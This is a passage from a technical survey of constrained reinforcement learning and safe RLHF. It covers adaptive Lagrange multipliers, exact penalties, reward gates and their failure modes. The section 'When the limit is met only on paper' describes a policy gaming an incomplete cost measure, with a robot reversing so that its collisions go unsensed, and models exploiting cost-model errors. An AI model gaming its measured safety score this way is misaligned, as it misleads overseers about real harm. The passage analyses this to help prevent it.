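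The starting value matters mostly early on. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for SafePO, a current code library, uses a starting value of 0.001, a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.035. By the identity above, if λ starts near zero, the policy has to break the limit for λ to reach its proper level. An engineer can avoid many of these violations by starting from the final multiplier of an earlier run, or from a trade-off estimated at two neighbouring weights. With gradient balancing, the natural starting value is 1.

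Many implementations also cap the multiplier. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves for reinforcement learning in general the bound on the multiplier that Wachi and colleagues gave for language models. The bound is the return that a cautious policy gives up, divided by its margin below the limit. Careful driving gives up 1 point against the best permitted return and beats the limit by 0.5, so the bound is 2. After the fivefold growth it is 10. A cap of 5 would be well above the initial bound, but after the growth it would hold λ at 5 and leave the robot driving fast permanently. The cap therefore has to grow with the rewards, and the log should record each time λ reaches it.

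Peng and colleagues limit overshoot differently, by slowing or stopping the running total while the excess is large. This helps early in training, when a poorly trained policy would otherwise drive λ far too high. After a jump in rewards, however, it could keep λ too low. If the total stopped growing whenever the excess was above 1, the warehouse robot's excess of 1.5 would freeze the total, and λ would never reach 10 unless K_P were at least 5.4.

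By the lag calculation, a first guess for the step size α is the rise in λ that may be needed, divided by the product of the typical excess and the number of updates the designer can tolerate. For λ to climb 8 points in 10 updates at an excess of 1.5, α must be about 0.53. This estimate doesn't apply directly to SafePO, which updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the signal. Under a constant excess, λ then rises by roughly the step size per update, however large the excess is. At a step size of 0.035, λ would take about 230 updates to climb 8 points.

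Convergence proofs such as Tessler and colleagues' require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. But Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, checked three widely used code libraries and found default step sizes for the multiplier 117 to 167 times those for the policy. The ratio overstates the difference in speed, but there is a clear reason to want a fast multiplier, since a slow one leaves a limit broken for a long time. In Baelde's simplified model, a sufficiently fast multiplier makes the multiplier and policy oscillate, and beyond a certain ratio the largest swings grow in proportion to it.

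*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the step size with other settings and computes a new multiplier from each batch. Its formula gives extra weight to the costs of high-scoring episodes, so it can impose a penalty before average cost reaches the limit. The method finds the best permitted policy exactly only if one of its settings is proportional to the right multiplier, which a designer doesn't know in advance and which grows with the rewards. If that setting stays fixed, the guaranteed ceiling on violations also rises with the possible gain in reward, so growing rewards can still weaken the guarantee even though the multiplier adapts.

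The last choice is how to measure cost. In the libraries that Baelde examined, the policy learns from a value model's predictions of cost, while the multiplier responds to the raw count. When the environment keeps changing, the model lags behind the count, and the mismatch can contribute to oscillation. In a test with cyclical changes, this oscillation occurred in 29 of 50 runs with an ordinary multiplier and in 2 of 50 with a PID multiplier. Baelde recommends using the model's estimate for both the policy and the multiplier. But if the model then underestimates cost by 0.2 collisions a day, the robot exceeds its limit by that amount while appearing to meet it. For a safety limit, the raw count seems the better default unless the environment has a strong cycle. Anyone who uses the model's estimate should check it against the count and adjust the limit to correct any bias.

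### A wrong step size compared with a wrong weight

Once the trade-off has reached 10, a fixed weight of 3 gives the wrong policy however long training lasts. With an adaptive multiplier λ, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the recovery from 54 updates to 534, but λ still settles at the same value. Too small a step size means slower training and more collisions, but the final policy can still be right if the run is long enough. If training at the smaller step size stops after 300 updates, λ has reached only 6.5 and the robot still drives fast, as it would under the fixed weight.

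A step size that is too large causes a different problem. At a step size of 10, the warehouse robot's multiplier would jump by 15 and fall by 5 at a time. A robot that could change policies instantly would still average 0.5 collisions a day, but a real one needs many updates to relearn, and its objective would keep changing in the meantime. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that RCPO and a PPO version of the adaptive multiplier are both sensitive to this setting, resulting in unstable training or a poor balance of safety and performance.

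The step size therefore also has to be picked in advance, and it too should grow with the rewards. But the range of step sizes that work is usually much wider than the range of fixed weights that work, as it was in Ramirez and colleagues' classifier test. A bad step size is also recognisable in the log. If it is too small, cost stays above the limit while λ climbs steadily. If it is too large, cost and λ both oscillate, slightly out of step. If λ is still climbing when the run ends, the policy has probably not yet met its limit.

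## Checking whether adaptive multipliers keep to the limit

The warehouse robot stays near its limit because it immediately switches to whichever policy scores better. Real policies change slowly and learn from noisy measurements, so only experiments can show how closely an adaptive multiplier keeps them to a limit.

### Fixed and adaptive weights on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a simple robot moves around while avoiding hazards, and in the other four, a legged robot runs as fast as it can under a speed restriction. For each task they trained with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the last, using ten random seeds per weight. They plotted return against cost for these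 runs to trace a frontier, the best return found at each level of cost. They also used the runs to read off the weight at which cost should equal a chosen limit.

They then trained separately with that weight, an ordinary adaptive multiplier and a PID multiplier, at two limits per task. The study took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, or about 57,000 hours on a single processor core. All runs used Stooke and colleagues' gradient balancing, so a weight of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence in every task.

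The table gives results for PointGoal1, where the robot drives to a goal past hazards, and for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each cell shows the average cost and then the average return.

| Task and limit | Best fixed weight | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 8.49, 5.8 | 9.06, 6.6 | 27.47, 22.3 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 25.48, 23.8 | 25.52, 22.8 | 30.84, 24.7 |
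| HalfCheetah, 25 | 4.82, 2,862 | 22.26, 2,746 | 16.76, 2,965 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 283.79, 4,089 | 315.36, 2,940 | 386.97, 3,366 |

No method was best in all 16 settings, which covered eight tasks with two cost limits each. Among methods whose average cost was within the limit, the ordinary multiplier had the highest return in seven settings, the PID multiplier in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining setting, PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. The ordinary multiplier exceeded the limit least often, in four settings and by at most 11 per cent. The other two methods each exceeded it in seven.

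Spoor and colleagues attribute the changing order to the slope of the frontier, which differs between tasks and between limits in the same task. On PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduces the fixed-weight robot's return by about three quarters, while loosening it beyond 25 raises the return only slightly. They therefore recommend testing each method at several limits, some where the frontier is steep and some where it is flat.

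The PID multiplier's settings probably explain its worst result. Its integral gain was 0.0001, while the ordinary multiplier's step size was 350 times as large. If the PID multiplier updates once every 20,000 steps, a run contains 1,750 updates, and an excess of 17 would raise the multiplier from 1 to only about 4 by the end of training. The best fixed weight at the limit of 10 was 4.67. Spoor and colleagues tested only this PID setting and acknowledge that others might behave differently.

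The fixed weight was chosen using 250 training runs per task, an advantage a designer would not normally have. On PointGoal1, the right weight fell from 4.67 to 2.31 when the cost limit rose from 10 to 25. Even with a weight chosen this way, retraining often missed the target. In PointCircle1, where a robot circles inside a boundary, the weight chosen for a limit of 25 produced a cost of only 4.75.

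Averages over ten seeds also hide failures in individual runs. On PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, the ordinary multiplier's average cost was 9.06, with a standard deviation of 2.46. If the costs follow a bell curve, about a third of the runs broke the limit, and the average would have to be about 6 for 95 per cent of runs to stay within it. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed weight's average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Costs can't be negative, so at least one run must have gone far over the limit. Some of the fixed weight's winning return may have come from such runs.

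### Signs of failure in the log

An engineer can often tell why a policy is missing its limit by plotting cost and multiplier together.

| Problem | Cost | Multiplier | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response | Stays above the limit for many updates | Climbs steadily | Larger step size |
| Oscillation | Crosses the limit in regular waves | Follows in similar waves, slightly later | Smaller step size or a proportional term |
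| Cap too low | Levels off above the limit | Stays at its maximum | Higher cap |
| Unattainable limit | Levels off above the limit | Climbs without end, or hits every new cap | Training on cost alone |
| Noisy estimates | Jumps around with no regular period | Jitters | More episodes per estimate |

Raising the cap on the multiplier helps show whether the cap was too low or the limit is unattainable. Suppose the aisles are so narrow that even the most careful driving causes 0.7 collisions a day, while the limit is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by at least 0.02 per update for as long as training lasts. If the algorithm divides each policy update by 1 + λ, the robot gradually stops learning to deliver parcels and still breaks the limit. Training a separate policy only to minimise collisions gives an estimate of the lowest attainable limit.

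For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives a formula for how much a larger multiplier helps. At the best policy for each λ, raising λ by one unit lowers the average cost at a rate of

variance of cost among answers to the same prompt / β

where β is the KL weight. If the model's answers to a prompt all have nearly the same cost, the variance is close to zero and a larger λ achieves almost nothing. The same paper warns that the best λ may not be finite, so its method searches for λ only up to a chosen bound. A search that ends at this bound needs the same check as a multiplier at its cap.

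Noise matters most when estimates come from few episodes. A warehouse robot that drives fast on a quarter of days, and has 2 collisions on each of those days, averages 0.5 collisions a day. An estimate from 10 days has a standard error of 0.27, more than half the limit, while one from 100 days has a standard error of 0.09. An ordinary multiplier adds up these errors, which largely cancel over many updates. Proportional and derivative terms pass each error directly into the penalty, so they need smoother estimates.

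### Correcting violations sooner

Several methods from 2026 try to shorten or prevent violations. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) strengthens the penalty while a policy is over its cost limit, by an amount that depends on how sensitive cost is to changes in the policy. A small change to the policy's parameters can alter cost by at most about the size of the change times the length of the cost gradient. If cost is 6 over the limit, the smallest change that brings it back to the limit has a size of about 2 when the gradient has length 3, and about 12 when the gradient has length 0.5.

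Their effective penalty weight is

λ + α × excess / (length of cost gradient)²

where α, between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the violation that one step should remove. With α at 0.3 and an excess of 6, the extra weight is 0.2 for a gradient of length 3 and 7.2 for one of length 0.5. The extra weight is zero within the limit, so the best permitted policy is still the same.

Belouadah and colleagues measured how many epochs of 20,000 steps a policy took to return to its limit after a violation. On PointGoal, CSPO took 3.1 epochs, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary multiplier and 6.5 for a PID one. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, CSPO took 2.3 epochs, the ordinary multiplier 20.7 and the PID multiplier 9.5. But APPO, which adds a penalty on the square of the excess to an ordinary multiplier, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks. CSPO also had more violations than the ordinary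 multiplier on PointButton (104 versus 83) and earned less reward than the PID multiplier on HalfCheetah (2,008 versus 2,798), although both met the limit on HalfCheetah.

At a cost limit of 25, the PID multiplier had a much lower return on PointGoal in these experiments than in Spoor and colleagues' study (6.4 compared with 24.7). Its cost was also lower, at 25.1 compared with 30.8. The two studies used different network sizes, training lengths and settings, so comparing PID with another method means comparing particular set-ups of each.

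CSPO's extra weight works like a proportional term that adjusts its own gain, so it can reduce swings but doesn't replace a permanent rise in λ when rewards grow. Belouadah and colleagues concede that noisy cost gradients make the scaling less effective, especially when costs are rare or change abruptly.

A different approach increases the penalty before the policy reaches its limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier whose effective weight grows as the margin below the limit shrinks:

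weight = 1 / (τ × margin), up to a maximum of τ

With τ at 20, the penalty weight is 0.5 for a robot 0.1 collisions below its limit and 2 for one 0.025 below. If cost can vary smoothly, the policy settles where the weight equals the marginal trade-off. If the trade-off then rose from 2 to 10, the margin would shrink from 0.025 to 0.005, but the robot would stay within its limit. If growing rewards pushed the trade-off above 20, the robot would break its limit permanently, because the designer chose τ before training.

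They tested the method on four running robots. The table gives average cost with 95 per cent confidence intervals over six seeds.

| Robot | Limit | Ordinary multiplier | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 ± 40 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 ± 61 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 432 ± 16 |

The narrower intervals are the most useful result, since a designer usually trains one policy and can't rely on an average over six. Returns were higher on all four robots too. Yang and colleagues also added a reward for exploring near the limit, so the barrier may not account for all of the improvement.

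### Why the last policy may be the wrong one

Oscillation can persist even when every measurement is exact. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain this with a simple game. In its smallest version, one player chooses x to maximise x × y, the other chooses y to minimise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size a, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + a²). When a = 0.1, they circle the solution and move 0.5 per cent further away each round, so the distance doubles after about 139 rounds.

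A policy and its multiplier can circle in a similar way. Ordinary methods often guarantee only that the average over all training rounds approaches the solution, but developers usually deploy the last model. Li and colleagues therefore make each update anticipate the next one. For the multiplier, they replace the current excess with

2 × current excess − previous excess

If the excess has fallen from 2 to 1.5, the update uses 1, so the multiplier grows more slowly before cost reaches the limit. Over a run, these steps add up to an ordinary multiplier plus a proportional term whose gain equals the step size, ignoring the floor at zero. The method is therefore closely related to PID control.

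The last policy and multiplier provably approach the solution at a geometric rate if some policy stays within the limit by some margin, scores are bounded, and the reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. This result applies when the policy can take any form. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that training ends near the solution, at a distance that depends on estimation and approximation errors.

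Li and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca-7B with the published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable, including 0.5 for the multiplier. The anticipating version ended within the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended less safe. The test shows that anticipation protects against overly large step sizes, but not that it has an advantage over a well-tuned ordinary multiplier.

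### Giving the policy its multiplier as an input

In some problems, an ordinary method cannot end training with a suitable policy. For example, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues study an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise stay at a base. No weights single out the right behaviour, so the researchers make the multiplier an input to the policy.

During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of situation and multiplier, and one policy learns what to do for each. During execution, the multipliers start at zero and keep changing:

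1. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps with the current multipliers.
2. It compares the time spent in each region with the requirement.
3. It raises the multiplier for a region it has neglected and lowers the one for a region it has visited more than required.
4. It repeats the process with the new multipliers, for as long as it operates.

As a neglected region's multiplier rises, it eventually becomes worthwhile for the agent to stay there. The multiplier then falls until the agent leaves again. The agent meets the requirements over the whole sequence, although none of these temporary behaviours meets them on its own.

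Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most η × B² / 2, where η is the multiplier's step size and B is the largest gap between a single step's measurement and its requirement. For this agent B is 2/3, so with a step size of 0.1 the shortfall is at most about 0.02, compared with a best possible reward of 0.33. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement. Such a policy exists here, because the agent can spend nearly half its time in each region if it stays for many steps and passes through the base only to change regions.

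The method requires the system to measure its own costs after deployment, which is easy for a robot that counts collisions and harder for a chatbot. It also allows good behaviour to offset bad behaviour. After two weeks without a collision, a warehouse robot's multiplier may have fallen to zero, and the robot will then drive fast until its record worsens.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes Sootla and colleagues' stricter use of the same idea. In their method, the policy receives its remaining cost allowance as an input, and its reward becomes minus infinity once the allowance runs out. The method is meant to keep practically every run within its allowance, not just the average. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove limits on total violations and lost reward over time.

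### Severe harm within an average limit

Even a perfectly enforced limit on the average harm score can permit serious harm. Suppose a chatbot's average must be at most zero, and its safe answers score −2 and its harmful answers 8. It can give a harmful answer one time in five, because 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0. Two models can also have the same average but differ in how harmful their worst answers are. If one scores 1 on every answer and the other scores 0 on 99 per cent of answers and 100 on the rest, both average 1, but on their worst 1 per cent of answers they score 1 and 100.

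Two projects from the University of Massachusetts address different parts of this problem. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, wanted assurance that a model's true average cost is within the limit, and not only the average in one sample. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains an adaptive multiplier against a stricter limit, which includes a margin for sampling error. It then measures the finished model's costs on the reserved prompts and computes the upper bound

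average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of prompts)

where t depends on the required confidence. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90 per cent confidence, the bound is only 0.10 above the measured average.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent, just below the 10 per cent the researchers allowed. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. In another experiment with one run per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

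HC-RLHF's guarantee still concerns the average cost, and the bound is least reliable for rare, severe costs. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 67 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 4,000. The formula also assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which can fail when a few extreme costs dominate. The researchers trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate safe from unsafe answers at zero. An average below zero therefore does not by itself mean that the answers are safe.

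*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost threshold, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. An equivalent test sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and requires the new model's cost to be no higher than the reference model's at any rank. Because few pairs of models pass this strict test, the paper's method, RAD, adds up the improvements across all ranks and uses an adaptive multiplier to keep the total above a chosen minimum.

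The sum leaves out any ranks at which the new model is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 2, while the new model's costs are 0 for 99 per cent of answers and 100 for the rest. The improvements add up to 1.98, close to the maximum of 2 if costs can't be negative, even though the highest cost has risen fiftyfold. The researchers acknowledge that a good total doesn't prove dominance. RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs. If all the weight were on the worst 1 per cent, this model would show no improvement and would fail.

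In the reported experiments, RAD's models were about as helpful as Safe RLHF's and less harmful, including on HarmBench, a set of prompts unlike the training data. A designer still has to choose how much weight each rank gets. The standard is also relative to a reference model, so a large improvement on a very harmful reference may still leave a model too harmful.

### When the limit is met only on paper

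A multiplier responds to measured cost, so it can't correct for harm that isn't measured. Suppose the warehouse robot's collision sensor is on its front bumper. The robot can still drive carefully for 10 points or fast for 14 points with 2 collisions. It then learns to drive fast in reverse, which earns 13 points and also causes 2 collisions, but the sensor doesn't detect them.

With a limit of 0.5 measured collisions a day, the robot earns the most by driving fast forwards on a quarter of days and in reverse on the rest. This raises its return from 11 to 13.25 points a day. The measured cost is 0.5 because collisions in reverse aren't counted, but the robot actually has 2 collisions every day, four times the limit. The multiplier falls from 2 to 0.5 because allowing more measured collisions now adds less return. The log therefore shows a higher return, a cost at the limit and a smaller multiplier,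 as it might if the robot had learned to drive fast safely. A larger multiplier would only make the robot reverse more often.

A cost model can fail in the same way when it scores a harmful answer too low. At the best policy for a given λ and KL weight β, scoring an answer 0.5 too low multiplies its odds, relative to a correctly scored answer, by exp(0.5 × λ / β). With β at 0.1, this factor is about 150 when λ is 1 and 22,000 when λ is 2. Raising the multiplier suppresses harms that the cost model scores correctly, but it also increases the policy's incentive to exploit the model's errors. Gao and colleagues found a comparable effect in reward models. Cost models trained on similar data presumably have the same weakness, but that experiment did not include them.

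Deployment can widen the gap further, because users' prompts differ from those in the training set. The guarantee for HC-RLHF assumes that prompts stay the same, and its developers warn that harmful requests may become more common or that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* has a similar weakness, because it calculates its multiplier once from a small set of prompts and reuses it for all later ones.

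Evaluating the finished model with the same cost model used in training will not reveal these errors. Li and colleagues' final evaluation has this limitation, but the HC-RLHF project also used GPT-4 as a separate judge. People need to review a sample of answers that the cost model considers safe, with extra attention to those that earn the highest reward. If none of 500 randomly chosen answers is harmful, the true share of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

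The engineer can then use the new labels to train the next version of the cost model, as in each round of Safe RLHF, and tighten the limit until that version is ready. If the cost model misses a third of harmful answers and the real limit is 1 per cent, the measured share must stay below 0.67 per cent. This correction applies only to the policy that the reviewers checked, because further training may favour the kinds of harm that the cost model still misses.

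## Giving safety priority through large penalties, gates and strict orderings

An adaptive multiplier adjusts to growing rewards only after some violations have occurred. To avoid this, designers can set a penalty so large that violations are never worthwhile, use a gate that withholds the task reward from unsafe behaviour, or rank safety strictly above the task so that no amount of reward can justify a violation. How large the penalty must be still depends on the scale of the reward. Gates and strict rankings largely avoid that problem, but noisy or mistaken safety scores can affect them more severely.

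### Charging only for the excess

An ordinary penalty charges for every collision, including those that the limit allows. An exact penalty charges only for the amount above the limit:

maximise R(π) − w × max(0, C(π) − d)

Policies within the limit incur no penalty, so return alone determines their ranking. In an earlier example, slow, brisk and reckless driving delivered 20, 23 and 36 parcels with 0, 1 and 4 collisions, and no ordinary weight made brisk driving the best of the three. With an exact penalty of weight w and a limit of one collision, reckless driving scores 36 − 3w, while the other two still score 20 and 23. Brisk driving wins at every weight above 4.33.

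In general, w must exceed the extra return per unit of excess for every policy over the limit. If there is no duality gap, it is enough for w to exceed λ*, the optimal multiplier. At λ*, no policy scores higher than R*, the best permitted return, so a policy that exceeds the limit by e has a return of at most R* + λ* × e. The exact penalty subtracts w × e, which leaves at most R* − (w − λ*) × e, and this is less than R*.

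*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) states a similar condition for its own penalty, assuming that some policy stays strictly within the limit. If the duality gap is not zero, λ* may not be large enough. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.5, the multiplier at the best permitted point is 0.58, but an exact penalty needs a weight above 1.73 to make that point the best overall. No ordinary fixed weight could do so.

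An exact penalty can become too small as task reward grows. In the two-policy robot example, the limit is 0.5 collisions a day and λ* is 2. At a weight of 3, driving fast on a quarter of days scores 11 and driving fast every day scores 14 − 3 × 1.5 = 9.5, so the robot stays within the limit. If all task rewards grow fivefold and the weight stays at 3, the scores become 55 and 65.5, and the robot drives fast every day. Preventing this would require a weight above 10.

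In theory, then, a designer could set w to a thousand and never adjust it. This is harder in training because the penalty switches on abruptly. The policy follows the reward gradient alone until it crosses the limit, where the penalty's gradient is added at full weight, so a large w can push the policy far back into the safe region. Belouadah and colleagues write that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large weights, and otherwise produce either overcautious policies or persistent violations. Penalizing the square of the excess avoids the abrupt switch but isn't exact. With a penalty of w / 2 × excess², the policy settles at an excess of about λ* / w, which is zero only if w is infinite.

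Hazra and colleagues smooth the penalty's corner at the limit by also rewarding a policy slightly for staying below it. Their effective weight is w above the limit and w × exp(−margin / α) below it, where the margin is the distance below the limit and α is a setting. If the trade-off between reward and safety near the limit is constant at λ*, the policy stops at a margin of α × log(w / λ*). With α = 0.5 and w = 10λ*, it stops 1.15 below a limit of 25. According to their theorem, the method reaches a solution of the original problem. This calculation suggests that this is only approximately true, because the policy gives up a little reward in exchange for a buffer below the limit. The buffer shrinks as rewards grow and disappears when λ* reaches w.

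In their tests on simulated running robots, this method stayed within the limit of 25 and earned more reward than P3O, an earlier method with an ordinary exact penalty. They attribute P3O's lower returns to the sharp change in gradient. Two other methods earned more reward on two of the robots but exceeded the limit.

### The theorem behind CS-RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, makes the main case for a fixed penalty weight in language-model training. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier with an exact penalty on average cost. They prove that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and the weight is at least R_max / ε, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best permitted policy.

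The constant in this theorem appears to be wrong by a factor of two. The proof supposes that the best policy exceeds the limit by more than ε, so its penalised score is below R_max − R_max = 0. The proof then reaches a contradiction by taking the best permitted policy to score at least 0, but that policy's reward can be negative under the stated assumption.

Suppose R_max is 1 and ε is 0.1, so the theorem gives a weight of R_max / ε = 10. A safe policy with a reward of −1 scores −1. An unsafe policy with a reward of 1 that exceeds the limit by 0.15 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it is preferred even though its excess is larger than ε. Since two rewards can differ by up to 2R_max, the weight has to be at least 2R_max / ε. A weight of R_max / ε is enough if no reward is negative, but the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so engineers should use the range of the scores in place of R_max.

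With a fixed weight, the guaranteed maximum by which the cost can exceed its limit grows in proportion to the range of scores. The cost in CS-RLHF is an estimated probability of harm, and the ablation sets the safety limit at 0.5. A weight of 30 then guarantees an excess of at most 0.1 if scores span 3 points and 0.3 if they span 9. At 15 points the guarantee rules nothing out, because a probability can't exceed 0.5 by more than 0.5.

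The bound is also looser than necessary. The weight it requires keeps growing as ε shrinks, although by the exact-penalty argument any weight above λ* gives an excess of zero. Wachi and colleagues' bound on λ* requires only a cautious model for comparison. Suppose a model that refuses most requests has a cost of 0.05, which is 0.45 below the limit, and loses 6 points of reward. Then any weight above 6 / 0.45, or about 13, ensures full compliance. For ε = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 6, the theorem requires a weight of 600. Both weights still grow with the rewards.

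Pandit and colleagues chose the weight by trying several values rather than using R_max, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty they added to the objective.

### A weight of 30 and a better cost model

In one experiment, Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed weight of 30 with a dynamic one that ranged from 3 to 10. Under the dynamic weight, nearly half of the previously unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, fell below the 0.5 threshold. Under the fixed weight, all answers to both jailbreak and ordinary prompts did. But many useful answers also lost much of their reward, and the team reports a significant drop in helpfulness.

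We can't conclude from this that fixed weights are safer than adaptive ones, because the fixed weight was also at least three times as large. A fair test would set the fixed weight to 10 or let the adaptive one rise to 30. In theory, raising an exact penalty above the necessary size doesn't make the best policy less helpful, so the drop in helpfulness probably arises in training, for example when noisy estimates of average cost trigger a very large correction.

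CS-RLHF also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from rankings, so it can score a safe answer above zero because annotators judged it slightly worse than an even safer one. Pandit and colleagues tested all four combinations of cost model and training objective and had people judge the answers.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
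|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Exact penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Exact penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone raised safety by 11 points, the exact penalty alone by 6, and the two together by 30. This is the paper's best evidence that the penalty itself contributes, stronger than the comparison of weights, but it comes from one test on prompts from the project's own collection. The adaptive multiplier may also have been at a disadvantage with the new cost model. The excess is at most 0.5 there, so the multiplier would have risen slowly with Safe RLHF's original step size.

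Human judges compared the full method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the full method won 59 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 54 per cent on helpfulness, a solid advantage but smaller than the table suggests.

An exact penalty can also apply to each answer separately, so that safe answers can't offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues use this version after training to choose the best of ten candidate answers. On 80 prompts, people judged the chosen answer safe 76 times, compared with 49 when the researchers applied the procedure to Safe RLHF.

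### Paying for the task only after a safety check

With a gate, developers don't have to decide how many points of reward to subtract for a given harm. An answer gets its task reward only if its safety score passes a threshold, and otherwise gets nothing or a fixed low amount. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used a variant in which the combined reward was the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. Being helpful therefore didn't increase the reward for a clearly unsafe answer.

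How well this resists growing rewards depends on how much reward a failed check takes away. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points a day by driving carefully and 14 by driving fast, but loses the whole day's reward if it has a collision. If fast driving leads to a collision with probability p, it earns 14 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than careful driving earns whenever p is below 29 per cent. Multiplying all rewards by five leaves that threshold unchanged, because the loss from a collision grows by the same factor. Adding 40 points to both daily rewards lowers it to 7 per cent. With a fixed penalty, the threshold changes when task rewards are multiplied but not when a constant is added to them.

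Added constants are a problem for learned rewards. If answers that fail the safety check earn 0 and a safe but clumsy answer scores −2 for helpfulness, training rewards the unsafe answer more. The designer has to set the value for failure below the lowest score a safe answer can get. Llama 2's rule has a related weakness, since an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 outranks a safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.10.

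The clearest measurements come from a test that gated a reward for brevity on correctness. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and rewarded short answers either always or only when they were correct. The table gives results on AIME, a hard competition. Before training, the model solved 55.4 per cent of the problems, and 85.6 per cent of its answers exceeded the length limit.

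| Algorithm | Brevity reward | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Always | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Always | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, the model learned within about 100 steps to keep its answers short, and its accuracy fell at first. That early fall was only slight with the gate. On AIME, gating improved accuracy under both algorithms, but only the gated GDPO run beat the untrained model. On four other problem sets, gating did not improve accuracy under GRPO. Under GDPO, it raised accuracy on two, left it level on one and lowered it slightly on one. The gate seems to protect the higher-priority goal and weaken the other, but the higher-priority goal here was correctness, which is easier to check than safety.

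### Where gates fail

A gate works poorly if its safety score is inaccurate. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF project's test set, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged 422 of the 466 safe answers as unsafe. A gate based on that model would remove the task reward from about nine in ten safe answers, and training would mostly teach the chatbot to avoid wording that the model flags. A weighted penalty with the same errors would also distort training, but the task reward for a very helpful answer could still outweigh a small mistaken penalty.

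Their own cost model, trained on the same data, flagged only 22 of the safe answers but passed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. These 8 would receive the full task reward, and if they are more helpful than a refusal, training makes similar answers more common. A higher threshold would stop some of them but also block more safe answers.

A gate can also remove the training signal, including the signal from the task reward. This happens when few answers pass the check and all failures earn the same reward, because most groups then contain only failures. Using the safety score itself as the reward below the threshold, as Llama 2 did, still rewards the model for making failing answers safer. Above the threshold, a gate doesn't reward further safety, so a policy may settle just over the line, where a small error in the score can change whether an answer passes.

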